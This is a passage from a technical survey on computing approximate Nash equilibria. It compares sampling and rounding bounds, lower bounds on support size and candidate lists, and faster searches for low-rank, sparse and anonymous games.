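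McDiarmid's inequality still wastes something. It allows for the possibility that all nk draws move a payoff by 1/k in the same direction, a total of n, although the payoff can never leave the range from 0 to 1. Babichenko and Peretz (2013), in *Approximate Nash Equilibria via Sampling*, avoided this waste by sorting the combinations into groups. For the nine above, the groups are:

- b₁c₁, b₂c₂, b₃c₃
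- b₁c₂, b₂c₃, b₃c₁
- b₁c₃, b₂c₁, b₃c₂

Each group uses every draw once, so the payoffs within a group are independent and Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average. With more opponents, the number of groups grows exponentially, which is too many for a union bound. But a few bad groups do no harm. The overall average can be off by ε/2 only if at least a fraction ε/4 of the groups are off by more than ε/4. The expected fraction of such groups is at most 2e^(−kε²/8) for any number of players. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the fraction reaches ε/4 is at most its expected value divided by ε/4, which is 8e^(−kε²/8)/ε. A union bound over the nm actions in the game then gives

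k ≥ 8(ln m + ln n + ln(1/ε) + ln 8)/ε².

The number of players now appears only inside a logarithm, but the bound has an extra ln(1/ε). Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*, turned the grouping argument into a general inequality and showed that slightly more draws make success likely, not just possible. Each halving of the chance of failure requires 8 ln 2/ε² more draws, or about 555 at ε = 0.1.

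For the earlier example with n = 20, m = 3, d = 6 and ε = 0.1, the bounds are as follows.

| Sampling bound | Sufficient k | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton and colleagues | 3n² ln(n²m)/ε² | about 851,000 |
| Hémon and colleagues | 2n ln(nm+n)/ε² | about 17,500 |
| Babichenko, graphical games | 8d(ln n + ln m)/ε² | about 19,700 |
| Babichenko and Peretz | 8 ln(8nm/ε)/ε² | about 6,800 |

Rounding needs only 285 for the same game in normal form and 90 in graphical form.

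In polymatrix games the difficulty with independence does not arise. A player's payoff is a sum with one term for each neighbour, so the payoff against the sampled strategies is the average of k independent numbers, the first computed from every neighbour's first draw, the second from their second draws, and so on. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies directly, and k > 2 ln(2nm)/ε² is enough. *Computing Constrained Approximate Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2017) quotes the general bound, which in the example gives 6,800, about seven times the 958 given by this one, while rounding still needs only 15.

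### Which guarantee is smaller?

Matching pennies shows why sampling needs a much finer grid than rounding when ε is small. In k draws, the share of heads typically misses the equilibrium value of 1/2 by about 1/(2√k), whereas the nearest multiple of 1/k misses it by at most 1/(2k). With k = 101, the errors are about 0.05 and 0.005. The sampled share is rarely the best grid point, so sampling needs k of order 1/ε², while rounding needs only order 1/ε.

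For two players, the sampling bound of Lipton and colleagues is smaller than the rounding bound when

12 ln m/ε² < m/(2ε), or m/ln m > 24/ε.

Better constants for sampling make the crossover come sooner. The table gives the number of actions above which sampling allows a coarser grid.

| Sampling bound for two players | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 ln m/ε² (Lipton and colleagues) | about 1,800 | about 24,200 |
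| 4 ln(2m+2)/ε² (Hémon and colleagues) | about 560 | about 7,700 |
| 2 ln(2m)/ε² (the argument above) | about 250 | about 3,550 |

Ortiz made the same distinction using running time. For two players, trying every point takes time (m/ε)^O(m) with the rounding bound, which is polynomial in 1/ε but exponential in m. With the sampling bound, the time is quasi-polynomial in m but exponential in 1/ε². Rounding therefore suits games with few actions and a small ε, and sampling those with many actions and a fixed ε. Graphical games usually have many players with few actions each, which favours rounding.

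Part of his comparison is out of date. He wrote that with several players, sampling gives a QPTAS only if n is small, for example at most proportional to log m. That condition comes from the n² in the first multi-player bound. Under the bound of Hémon and colleagues, k is at most of order log N for fixed ε, where N is the size of the payoff table, so the search takes N^O(log N) time for any n.

Babichenko and colleagues used the logarithmic bound to improve this further, deriving a running time of N^O(log log N) when m is at most polynomial in n, and N^O(log log log N) when m is constant. For constant m, this grows more slowly than the N^O(log(log N/ε)) that Daskalakis and Papadimitriou obtained from rounding, but the advantage appears only in games too large to write out. With two actions per player and ε = 0.1, sampling needs a smaller s than rounding only when there are at least about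 960 players, and a payoff table for that many players would have more than 2^960 entries.

### Does sampling find only one equilibrium?

For every exact equilibrium, the sampling theorem of Lipton and colleagues guarantees a k-uniform ε-equilibrium in which both players' payoffs are within ε of their payoffs in the exact one. A search through all k-uniform pairs therefore finds a match for the payoffs of every exact equilibrium. Lipton and colleagues pointed out that someone who knows an equilibrium's payoffs can use this search to find an ε-equilibrium with nearly the same payoffs. Ortiz also claimed that rounding captures all ε-equilibria while sampling can guarantee only one, but this understates what the theorem guarantees for sampling.

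This freedom to choose the starting point is useful in practice. According to Deligkas and colleagues, a version of the search for two-player games finds an ε-equilibrium whose total payoff is at least as high as that of any ε′-equilibrium with ε′ < ε. This would not be possible if the guarantee covered only one arbitrary equilibrium.

Sampling does not preserve the equilibrium's probabilities. As in the example with 10,000 actions, the match may leave out most of the actions that the exact equilibrium uses, and several equilibria may share one match. Rounding gives each exact equilibrium a grid point close to it in both probability and payoff. It still does not list all ε-equilibria, because there are usually infinitely many and most lie off the grid.

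### Must the grid grow with the number of players?

The required fineness must grow on the order of log m, as Althöfer showed for two-player games. Whether the log n term is also needed is a separate question, which matters mainly when players have many neighbours, because the rounding bound for graphical games does not depend on n.

Sampling requires the number of draws to grow with log n. Babichenko and colleagues considered many separate pairs playing matching pennies. With fewer draws, some player almost certainly draws the same side every time, which gives the partner a large regret. But the grid of resolution 2 contains the exact equilibrium of all these games at once, so the failure comes from the random draws and does not show that a finer grid is needed.

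The log n disappears if a few players may have large regrets. Arieli and Babichenko (2017), in *Simple approximate equilibria in games with many players*, required only that a fraction 1−δ of the players have regret at most ε, and proved that k ≥ 32 ln(8m/(εδ))/ε² is then enough for any number of players. In a random draw, each player has regret at most ε with probability above 1−δ. The expected share of such players is therefore above 1−δ, and some draw achieves at least that share, so the proof needs no union bound over players. For fixed m, ε and δ, trying all the grid points takes time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, but the degree is high. With two actions and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound gives k of about 23,600, and the number of grid points is roughly the 14.5th power of 2^n.

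Arieli and Babichenko could neither prove nor disprove that a constant resolution is enough for ordinary ε-equilibria, but they showed that searching next to an exact equilibrium can fail. In their game, 2b players form pairs that play matching pennies. Every set of b of these players has an observer, who can take a safe payoff of 1/2 or bet that about half of the set will play heads. In the only exact equilibrium, each paired player plays heads with probability 1/2, and the bet wins about 95% of the time. On a coarse grid that excludes 1/2, each paired player must favour heads or tails, so at least b of them favour the same side, even if the rounding is coordinated. The observer of those b players then wins the bet less than 3% of the time. A neighbouring point can work only if the grid has a resolution of at least order √(log n).

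Coordinated rounding works at constant resolution in a class of games that Arieli and Babichenko call majority matching-pennies games, and the proof depends on a result from 2026. The players form two groups, and each player interacts with some members of the other group. Everyone chooses +1 or −1. Players in one group win if they match the majority of their opponents, and players in the other group win if they do not. Everyone choosing each action with probability 1/2 is an exact equilibrium. On a grid that excludes 1/2, each player must lean slightly towards +1 or −1, and a player stays almost indifferent only if the opponents' leanings nearly cancel.

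Choosing leanings that cancel for every player at once is a problem in discrepancy theory, which studies how to colour items red or blue so that many overlapping sets are all nearly balanced. The Beck–Fiala conjecture of 1981 states that if no item belongs to more than t sets, some colouring keeps every imbalance within a constant times √t. An imbalance of that size is small enough here, because the sum of t random choices of +1 or −1 also fluctuates by about √t. Arieli and Babichenko proved that, for games with payoffs between −1 and 1 in which all players have similar numbers of opponents, the conjecture is equivalent to the existence of a constant resolution at which some neighbouring grid point is a 0.4-equilibrium.

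*An Exposition of the Õ(log^(1/4) n) Bound for the Komlós Problem* (2026) explains that the Beck–Fiala conjecture follows from a more general conjecture by Komlós. *An elementary proof of the Komlós conjecture* (2026) proves the general conjecture, so these games have such a constant resolution for any number of players.

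## How small can a set of candidate strategies be if it ignores the payoffs?

For two players with m actions each and a small ε, a list of candidates chosen before seeing the payoffs must contain m^(Ω(log m)) pairs of strategies, where the Ω hides a positive constant factor. For a fixed ε, the sampling search's list is already this short, apart from the constant in the exponent. The proof needs no unproved assumption about PPAD or P and NP.

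It builds on simpler results about a strategy's support, the set of actions it uses with positive probability. A strategy on the grid of resolution k uses at most k actions, so a game whose approximate equilibria all have large supports needs a fine grid.

### Two-player games that need many actions

Three actions are enough to achieve a regret of at most 1/2 in any two-player game. In *A Note on Approximate Nash Equilibria*, Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou take any action a of player 1, player 2's best response b to a, and player 1's best response c to b. Player 1 plays a and c with probability 1/2 each, and player 2 always plays b. Player 1 plays a best response half the time, so player 1's regret is at most 1/2. Player 2's regret is also at most 1/2, because b is a best response to a and player 2 can gain by deviating only when player 1 plays c.

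Smaller errors can require supports that grow with log m. Althöfer proved this for ε below 1/4, even in zero-sum games. In a game like his, player 1 has ℓ actions, and player 2 has one action for each set of ℓ/2 of player 1's actions. Player 1 receives 1 if the set player 2 chooses contains player 1's action, and otherwise player 2 receives 1.

Suppose player 1 uses at most ℓ/2 actions. Player 2 can then win for certain by choosing a set that avoids them all. In an ε-equilibrium, player 2 must therefore win with probability at least 1−ε, which leaves player 1 with at most ε. But every set contains half of player 1's ℓ actions, so those ℓ actions earn 1/2 on average and at least one earns 1/2 or more. Player 1's regret is therefore at least 1/2 − ε, which exceeds ε when ε is below 1/4. With ℓ = 20, player 1 has to use at least 11 actions, while player 2 has 184,756 actions and needs only two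 of them, a set and its complement.

This game cannot give a limit much above 1/4. If player 1 always plays the same action, and player 2 plays that action about a quarter of the time and the others with equal probability, both players' regrets are only slightly above 1/4.

Feder, Nazerzadeh and Saberi closed the gap between 1/4 and 1/2 in 2007 with a random game. For each pair of actions, a fair coin flip determines which player receives 1, and the other receives 0. The payoffs add to 1, so in any profile some player expects at most 1/2. If that player has an action that wins against every action the opponent plays with positive probability, the player's regret is at least 1/2.

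When supports are small, both players almost certainly have such an action. A given action wins against t given actions of the opponent with probability 2^(−t), so the chance that none of the m actions does is (1 − 2^(−t))^m. There are C(m, t) possible sets of t actions for each player, and the union bound shows that a suitable game exists if

2·C(m, t)·(1 − 2^(−t))^m < 1.

For large m, this holds with t equal to about log₂ m − 2 log₂ log₂ m. When each player has a million actions, it holds for t = 12, so there is a game of this size in which some player uses at least 13 actions in every ε-equilibrium with ε < 1/2. The grid of resolution 12 therefore contains no such equilibrium of that game, whereas the sampling argument guarantees that the grid of resolution 121 contains a 0.49-equilibrium.

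### More players and smaller errors

Briest, Goldberg and Röglin (2008), in *Approximate Equilibria in Games with Few Players*, extended the random game to n players, with one winner for each combination of actions. Some player expects at most 1/n, so a guaranteed win would raise that player's payoff by at least 1 − 1/n. For any ε below 1 − 1/n, an ε-equilibrium must therefore use a total of at least order (log m)^(1/(n−1)) actions. The printed theorem sets ε = 1 − 1/n, but ε must be smaller, because they also show that every game has a (1 − 1/n)-equilibrium in which no player uses more than two actions. Hémon and colleagues independently found the same threshold.

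The lower bound on support size weakens quickly as players are added, because a winning action has to beat every combination of the opponents' actions, and there are t^(n−1) combinations if each of the n players uses t actions. With a million actions per player, the bound implies that some player needs more than 12 actions in a two-player game, but only more than two in a three-player game.

The factor 1/ε² in the sampling bound is also necessary for some zero-sum games. *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* considers random tables in which each entry is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With high probability, any strategy whose guarantee is within a factor 1+ε of the best possible has support size of order at least (log m)/(pε²). This matches an upper bound by Lipton and Young up to a constant factor.

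### Well-supported equilibria need more

The three-action method can give player 1 an action a that earns 0 when c earns 1, so its result may not be well supported for any ε below 1. In *Polylogarithmic Supports are required for Approximate Well-Supported Nash Equilibria below 2/3*, Anbalagan, Norin and colleagues (2013) proved that no other method with supports of two actions can guarantee an ε below 1 either. They also proved that, for ε below 2/3, some two-player games require supports of order at least (log m)^(1/3).

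In their game, N teams play a round-robin tournament in which a coin flip decides each match. Player 1 chooses a team, and player 2 chooses a group of t teams. Player 2 receives 1 if the group contains player 1's team, and player 1 receives 1 if that team beat every team in the group. If player 1 uses at most t teams, player 2 has a group that contains them all. If player 2 uses at most t groups, these contain at most t² teams, and when N is large enough some other team beat all of those. So when both players use at most t actions, each can earn 1, and in a well-supported ε-equilibrium with ε < 2/3 every action in use earns more than 1/3.

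Anbalagan and colleagues show by counting that this would require a cycle of four actions in which each wins against the one before: a team w, a group X containing w, a team z that beat all of X, and a group Y that contains z and lost entirely to w. Then z beat w and w beat z, which is impossible. The cube root comes from the size of the tournament. A team that beat t² given teams is likely to exist only if N is roughly 2^(t²) or more, and there are about N^t groups, so log m is of order t³.

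The proof stops at 2/3 because a cycle of six actions, three for each player, is possible. If both players mix evenly over such a cycle, every action they use earns at least 1/3, which is within 2/3 of the maximum.

*Large Supports are required for Well-Supported Nash Equilibria* (Anbalagan, Huang and colleagues, 2015) covers the remaining range, but without a rate of growth. For every ε below 1 and every fixed t, it shows that there is a two-player game with payoffs of 0 and 1 in which some player must use more than t actions. In these games, any t actions of one player all lose to a single reply. If neither player uses more than t actions, each can therefore again earn 1. Every action in use must then earn something, so it wins against some action the opponent uses. Following these wins backwards eventually repeats an action and closes a cycle of at most 2t actions.

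They still had to construct games without such short cycles. They used a theorem from additive number theory that provides, for a suitable q, a set Y of remainders modulo q. Every remainder is a difference of two members of Y, but no sum of a chosen number of members is 0. In their graph, an arrow runs from one remainder to another whenever the first minus the second lies in Y. Any two remainders receive arrows from a common third because their difference is also a difference of two members of Y. The graph has no short cycles because the members of Y along such a cycle would sum to 0. A further construction extends this from pairs to sets of t and turns the graph into a game. This disproved the conjecture of Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou that supports of size three are enough for ε = 2/3 in games with payoffs of 0 and 1.

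### Candidates fixed before the game is known

A lower bound on support size does not by itself give a lower bound on the length of a list, because the list may include strategies with large supports. In the random two-player game above, the uniform strategy is the only candidate needed. If both players choose uniformly among a million actions, every action wins about half the time, and both regrets are typically below 0.01.

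Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2011), in *On Oblivious PTAS's for Nash Equilibrium*, showed that no short list works for every game. They call an algorithm oblivious if it draws pairs of mixed strategies from a distribution that depends only on m and ε, and uses the payoffs only to test each pair. Searching a fixed list is a special case, equivalent to drawing from the list at random. They proved that for some games an oblivious algorithm has to test, on average, at least on the order of

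m^((0.8 − 34ε)·log₂ m)

pairs. This rules out an oblivious PTAS for two-player games in general, although some special classes of games have one. The theorem, first presented in 2009, concerns well-supported equilibria and payoffs between −1 and 1. On the scale from 0 to 1 the 34 becomes 68, so the bound grows with m only if ε is below about 0.012.

The proof embeds Althöfer's game in a larger one. Let m = C(ℓ, ℓ/2), and choose a set S containing ℓ of player 1's m actions. Each action of player 2 corresponds to a subset of S of size ℓ/2. If player 1 plays an action outside S, player 1 receives −1 and player 2 receives 1. If player 1 plays an action in S, the players compete for a payoff of 1, as in Althöfer's game. Each choice of S gives a different game.

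In a well-supported equilibrium, player 1 never plays outside S, because every action inside S earns at least 0. Some action in S earns at least 1/2, so player 1 earns at least 1/2 − ε, which leaves at most 1/2 + ε for player 2. Player 2 could instead choose the half of S that player 1 uses least, and would then win whenever player 1 plays in the other half. That other half therefore has total probability at most 1/2 + 2ε, so player 1's strategy is within total variation distance 4ε of the uniform distribution on S.

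Two of these games can therefore share a candidate only if their sets are almost the same. If two sets differ in j of their ℓ actions, the uniform distributions on them are j/ℓ apart, so sharing requires j/ℓ ≤ 8ε. For ℓ = 20 and m = 184,756, there are about 9 × 10^86 sets. At ε = 0.01, which is 0.005 on the scale from 0 to 1, the sets can differ in at most one action. Each set has about 3.7 million others that differ from it in one action, so at least 2 × 10^80 games need separate candidates. Drawing candidates at random does not help, because under any distribution some game has at most a 1 in 2 × 10^80 chance of getting a suitable candidate on each draw.

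The published formula gives only about 10^42 in this example because its constants are rough. For large m, counting neighbours directly gives an exponent close to (1 − 16ε)·log₂ m on the scale from 0 to 1. This extends the result to any ε below 1/16.

The exponents of this bound and the sampling search are both proportional to log m, but they depend on ε very differently. At ε = 0.005 on the scale from 0 to 1, the published lower bound has an exponent of about 0.66 ln m, while the search checks up to about m^(160,000 ln m) pairs of lists. The family of hidden games cannot show whether the factor 1/ε² is necessary, because one candidate for each set S is enough for these games, however small ε is.

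### Candidates chosen with a hint

An algorithm might avoid this limit by using some information about the payoffs. *Sum-of-Squares meets Nash* (Kothari and Mehta, 2018) studies algorithms that receive a summary computed from the payoff tables. The summary is a solution to a relaxed version of the equilibrium conditions. This relaxation comes from the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a family of relaxations used in optimisation that take more computation as they get stricter. The summary resembles a list of averages over a distribution of equilibria, but a distribution with those averages may not exist. The algorithm can spend unlimited time choosing candidates and can use the failure of earlier ones to choose the next.

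Even so, for some constant ε, either the time to compute the relaxation or the number of candidates must be at least m^(Ω(log m)). This bound also covers ordinary ε-equilibria. When ε is of order 1/m⁴ or smaller, the bound rises to 2^(Ω(m)). Kothari and Mehta prove this by constructing many games that share one relaxed solution, which therefore can't be used to tell them apart, even though the approximate equilibria of any one game are far from those of every other.

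### Methods that read the payoffs

These limits don't apply to an algorithm that reads the payoff tables before choosing its candidates. Such an algorithm can easily solve the hidden games of Daskalakis and Papadimitriou. Every action outside S earns player 1 exactly −1 whatever player 2 does, so the algorithm can find S in one pass through the table. In one exact equilibrium, player 1 chooses uniformly from S, and player 2 chooses one half of S or the other with equal probability.

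Polynomial-time algorithms that use the payoffs also achieve errors below 1/2, the limit for supports of constant size. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou reached about 0.38 for every two-player game in *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria*. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists about 0.31 as the best guarantee. In some games, these algorithms must return strategies whose supports grow with log m.

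## Which games need far fewer candidate strategies?

A search needs far fewer candidates when a few numbers capture everything that matters about a strategy, because it can discretise those numbers instead of the whole strategy. This works in two-player games when the sum of the two payoff tables has low rank or few non-zero entries, and in games with many players when payoffs depend only on how many players choose each action. A search can also use fewer candidates if it allows a few players to have large regrets.

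### Listing payoffs instead of strategies

Let A and B be the payoff tables of players 1 and 2, and let C = A + B. If the players use mixed strategies x and y, their regrets add up to

max_i (Ay)_i + max_j (xB)_j − xCy.

Here (Ay)_i is player 1's expected payoff from action i against y, (xB)_j is player 2's expected payoff from action j against x, and xCy is the players' total expected payoff. The sum is zero at an exact equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so finding an equilibrium means minimising it. This is difficult because of xCy, the only term that multiplies one player's unknown probabilities by the other's. In a zero-sum game C is zero, so the term vanishes and linear programming finds an exact equilibrium quickly.

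If we knew the vector u = Cy for some equilibrium, the last term would become x·u, which is linear in x, and a linear program would again be enough. Alon, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *The Approximate Rank of a Matrix and its Algorithmic Applications*, therefore search over candidates for u. For each candidate, they minimise the expression with x·u in place of xCy, requiring every entry of Cy to be within ε/2 of the corresponding entry of u. This replacement changes the expression by at most ε/2. If u is close enough to the vector Cy of an exact equilibrium, the minimum is at most ε/2, so the regrets of the resulting strategy pair add up to at most ε.

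The number of candidates depends on the rank of C. A table has rank 1 if each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column, and rank r if it is a sum of r such tables but no fewer. For a rank-2 example, take two firms with 100 plans each for a joint venture. Plan i of firm 1 divides a budget between research and marketing in shares a_i and b_i, which add up to 1. Plan j of firm 2 determines how much each is worth, p_j and q_j, both between 0 and 1. The joint profit is

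C_ij = a_i·p_j + b_i·q_j,

and the firms may split it by any rule, so A itself can have rank 100.

Firm 2's mixed strategy has 99 free probabilities, but it affects the joint profit only through two averages, P of the p_j and Q of the q_j. With ε = 0.1, it is enough to try 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 for each average. Some candidate is then within 0.05 of the equilibrium's P and Q, and because a_i + b_i = 1, every entry of u is within 0.05 too. The search solves 100 linear programs, one for each combination of values, whereas the sampling search for a general game of this size has to check about 10^291 pairs.

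For any C of rank r with entries between −1 and 1, a volume argument shows that (1 + 4/ε)^r candidates are enough, which is 1,681 when r = 2 and ε = 0.1. The possible vectors fill an irregular r-dimensional body, so to list the candidates, Alon and colleagues cover it with small copies of a symmetric body placed on a lattice. The whole search takes (1/ε)^O(r) time multiplied by a polynomial in m, which makes it an FPTAS when r is fixed and a PTAS when r grows like log m.

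Kannan and Theobald had already handled fixed rank in *Games of fixed rank*. Sources differ on their running time: Alon and colleagues give it as m raised to a polynomial in r and 1/ε, whereas *Enumerating the Nash equilibria of rank 1-games* (2007) gives it as polynomial in the input length and 1/ε for each fixed rank. On either account, handling logarithmic rank was new in 2013.

### Tables that are only close to low rank

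Changing every entry of C by at most ε/2 changes xCy by at most ε/2, so the search also works, with slightly different constants, if C is close to a table of low rank. Some tables of full rank meet this condition. For example, if the players' payoffs add up to 1 when they choose the same action and to 0 otherwise, then C is the identity matrix, which has rank m but can be approximated by a table of rank about (log m)/ε².

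The identity matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that its entries are the pairwise inner products of a list of vectors, one for each action. Projecting the vectors at random into about (log m)/ε² dimensions almost preserves all the inner products. This gives a PTAS with running time m^(O(log(1/ε)/ε²)) for every game in which C is positive semidefinite.

For other tables, the computer has to find the low-rank approximation first. Alon, Lee and Shraibman (2014) knew of no fast way to find the best one, but they could find one whose rank is larger by only a logarithmic factor. Their paper, *The Cover Number of a Matrix and its Algorithmic Applications*, also proves a running-time bound that needs no low-rank approximation, m^(O(v/ε²)), where v is the table's VC dimension. For a table with two values, v is the largest number of columns on which the rows show every possible pattern. Since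 v columns have 2^v patterns, v is at most log₂ m, and the bound is never worse than the quasi-polynomial time of Lipton and colleagues, up to the constant in the exponent.

### Payoff tables with few non-zero entries

In very sparse games, a single candidate is often enough. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and neither player's payoff table has more than z non-zero entries in any row or column. If both players choose uniformly among their m actions, no action earns more than z/m, so neither player's regret exceeds z/m. With z = 10 and m = 1,000, this bound is 0.01. Uniform play is therefore an ε-equilibrium whenever m is at least z/ε. Smaller games have bounded size for fixed z and ε, so exhaustive search can handle them. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou credit this observation to Shang-Hua Teng. They contrast it with a theorem of Chen, Deng and Teng that finding an equilibrium with error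 of order 1/m⁶ is PPAD-complete even when z = 10.

Uniform play gives the players almost no payoff. If both receive 1 for choosing the same one of 1,000 actions and 0 otherwise, uniform play and always choosing action 1 are both exact equilibria, but the first gives each player 0.001 and the second gives each player 1. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's original method avoids this problem by using a grid. *Nash Equilibrium for Sparse Games* (2009), a blog post by Richard Lipton, gives the proof. At most z of the opponent's probabilities affect the payoff of any action, and rounding to a grid of resolution 2z/ε changes each of them by at most ε/(2z), so the payoff changes by at most ε/2. The resolution does not depend on m. The search takes m^(O(z/ε)) time and can approximate the payoffs of any exact equilibrium.

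Barman (2014), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria and Dense Subgraphs via an Approximate Version of Carathéodory's Theorem*, allows A and B to be full of non-zero entries, provided that their sum has few in each column. For example, two shops might compete for a fixed number of customers, so that their payoffs add up to a constant unless they choose the same location, in which case both lose money. Subtracting the constant from the sum leaves a table C with one non-zero entry in each column. C has rank m, so a search based on exact rank does not help. Conversely, the joint-venture table has rank 2 but may have no zeros.

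Barman's search also lists candidates for u = Cy, which is a weighted average of the columns of C. Carathéodory's theorem, a classical result in geometry, states that any weighted average of vectors in D dimensions is also a weighted average of at most D+1 of them. If an approximation is acceptable, the number need not depend on D. To state this, measure a vector v by its p-norm, (Σ|v_i|^p)^(1/p), which is ordinary length for p = 2 and approaches the largest entry as p grows. If every vector in a set has p-norm at most γ, where p is at least 2, then for any weighted average of them there is a list of

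4pγ²/τ²

vectors from the set whose plain average is within τ of it in p-norm. Barman notes that this also follows from Maurey's lemma, an older result in analysis.

The proof draws N vectors at random with the given weights and bounds the expected distance between their average and the true one.

1. Comparing the sample with a second, independent sample instead of the true average can only increase the expected distance.
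2. The two samples have the same distribution, so swapping any pair of corresponding draws changes nothing. The proof may therefore give the difference between each pair a random sign.
3. Separating the two samples again leaves at most twice the expected p-norm of a sum of N vectors with random signs, divided by N.
4. Random signs make most of such a sum cancel. Khintchine's inequality bounds its expected p-norm by γ√(pN), so the expected distance is at most 2γ√(p/N).

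This equals τ when N = 4pγ²/τ², so some sample is within τ. The argument treats the vector as a whole, so it avoids the union bound that introduced log m into the general sampling bound.

It remains to choose p. If the entries of C lie between −1 and 1 and each column has at most z non-zero entries, the columns have p-norm at most z^(1/p). Setting p = log₂ z makes this bound 2. (Barman takes z to be at least 4.) No entry of a vector exceeds its p-norm, so an average within ε/2 in p-norm is close enough for the linear program. Lists of 64 log₂ z/ε² columns are therefore enough, and the search takes m^(O(log z/ε²)) time. This is a PTAS for fixed z. When z = m, the running time has the same form as the bound of Lipton and colleagues.

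The constants make the gain purely theoretical. A union bound over the entries would need 8 ln(2m)/ε² columns for the same accuracy, and with z = 16, Barman's count is smaller than this only when each player has more than about 4 × 10^13 actions.

### Equilibria that spread over many actions

If some equilibrium gives every action it uses a probability of at least 0.1, each player's support has at most ten actions, and a computer can try all supports up to that size. Surprisingly, games with the opposite property are also easy in theory. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou considered two-player games with an equilibrium in which no probability exceeds c/m, for a constant c. Each player then uses at least m/c actions, which is far too many for a search over supports.

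The algorithm picks lists of k = 16 ln m/ε² actions uniformly at random. If the lists were instead drawn from the unknown equilibrium, nearly all of them would be good, meaning that they approximately preserve the opponent's payoffs. Each particular list would be drawn with probability at most (c/m)^k, so nearly (m/c)^k of the m^k possible lists must be good. A uniformly random list is therefore good with probability about c^(−k), and the expected number of attempts needed to find a good pair is of order m^(32 ln c/ε²). This is polynomial in m for fixed c and ε, though at c = 2 and ε = 0.1 it is about m^2,200.

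A large support does not by itself reduce the number of candidates needed. Mixing a little uniform play into any equilibrium produces an approximate equilibrium that uses every action, so games with such equilibria are about as hard as games in general. The reduction comes from no action having a large probability. The hard cases seem to lie between equilibria on a few actions and equilibria whose probabilities are all very small. For example, the hidden games behind Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's lower bound for fixed lists have probabilities of about 1/log₂ m.

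Babichenko later proved the result for any fixed number of players. Barman replaced the random picks with a deterministic search and gave a time bound that combines small probabilities with sparsity. If no equilibrium probability exceeds 1/M, the search takes m^(O(t/ε²)) time, where t is the larger of 2 log₂(z/M) and 2. An approximate equilibrium can therefore still be found quickly in a game with many non-zero entries, provided the equilibrium is spread out enough to keep z/M small.

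### Anonymous games

*Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2007) illustrates anonymous games with the decision whether to attend a conference. Each player cares only about how many others attend, though players may have different preferences about that number. With two actions, each player's payoffs take only 2n numbers to describe. But each player is affected by all n−1 others, so d = n−1 and the general rounding guarantee requires a grid of resolution (n−1)/ε.

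They showed that a resolution of order 1/ε² is enough for any number of players. The other players affect a player's expected payoff only through the distribution of how many of them choose the second action. For any resolution s, all the probabilities can be rounded to multiples of 1/s so that this distribution moves by O(1/√s) in total variation distance. The proof in the paper gives the weaker bound O(1/s^(1/4)), and they state that a more delicate argument gives O(1/√s).

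Rounding each player's strategy separately cannot achieve this. Suppose each of 1,000 players attends a conference with probability 0.001, and s = 10. The nearest multiple of 0.1 is 0, so after separate rounding nobody attends. Coordinated rounding moves ten players up to 0.1 and the other 990 down to 0, which keeps the expected attendance at 1.

| Number attending | Before rounding | Separate rounding | Coordinated rounding |
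|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 1 | 0.349 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.387 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0 | 0.194 |
| 3 or more | 0.080 | 0 | 0.070 |

Separate rounding moves the distribution by 0.63, and coordinated rounding moves it by 0.03. Each player faces only the other 999 players, which raises the coordinated figure to at most 0.04. So if the original profile is an equilibrium, coordinated rounding gives a 0.08-equilibrium. The general guarantee would need a resolution of about 12,500 to reach the same ε of 0.08.

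Matching the expected count works here because, when many events are each unlikely, the number that occur has nearly a Poisson distribution, which is determined by its mean. When probabilities are further from 0 and 1, the variance matters too, so Daskalakis and Papadimitriou group the players whose probabilities lie between the same two multiples of 1/s, and round some of each group up and the rest down. This approximately preserves the mean and variance, and the count's distribution is close to a shifted Poisson distribution with the same mean and variance, both before and after rounding.

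Anonymity also shortens the search, because the algorithm only has to consider how many players use each grid point. With 1,000 players and s = 10, there are about 3 × 10^23 ways to divide the players among the 11 points, compared with 11^1,000 strategy profiles. For each division, the algorithm checks whether it can assign players to points so that each player's strategy is an approximate best response. With s of order 1/ε², the search takes n^(O(1/ε²)) time.

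Some anonymous games need no mixed strategies. If one player switching actions changes every other player's payoff by at most a small amount of order λ, the game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player plays a single action, with an error of order m²λ. In the conference example, λ is of order 1/n if preferences change steadily with attendance, so the error shrinks to zero as the number of players grows.

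For two actions, Daskalakis (2008), in *An Efficient PTAS for Two-Strategy Anonymous Games*, later gave a faster search. The exponent of n in its running time does not depend on ε, although the time is still exponential in 1/ε. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou then proved a lower bound for oblivious methods, which draw a collection of n mixed strategies and then test whether some assignment of them to the players works. For games with two actions and three types of player, where payoffs may depend on how many players of each type choose each action, any such method needs a number of candidates exponential in at least (1/ε)^(1/3).

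Their faster algorithm avoids this limit by using the payoffs while it builds the profile. It relies on the moments of the count (the averages of the count, its square, its cube and so on). If two sums of independent 0-or-1 choices agree in their first t moments, the distance between their distributions shrinks exponentially with t, for any number of players, so about log(1/ε) moments are enough. The algorithm tries the possible values of these moments and, for each, looks for strategies that produce them and are close to best responses for the players. The running time falls to a polynomial in n multiplied by (1/ε)^(O(log²(1/ε))).

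### Letting a few players have large regrets

An (ε, η)-weak approximate equilibrium is a profile in which at most a fraction η of the players have regret above ε. Deng and colleagues take the definition from Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein. If the number of players n is below 1/η, no player can have regret above ε, so the profile is an ordinary ε-equilibrium. Arieli and Babichenko's sampling bound uses this relaxation and does not depend on the number of players or their number of neighbours d.

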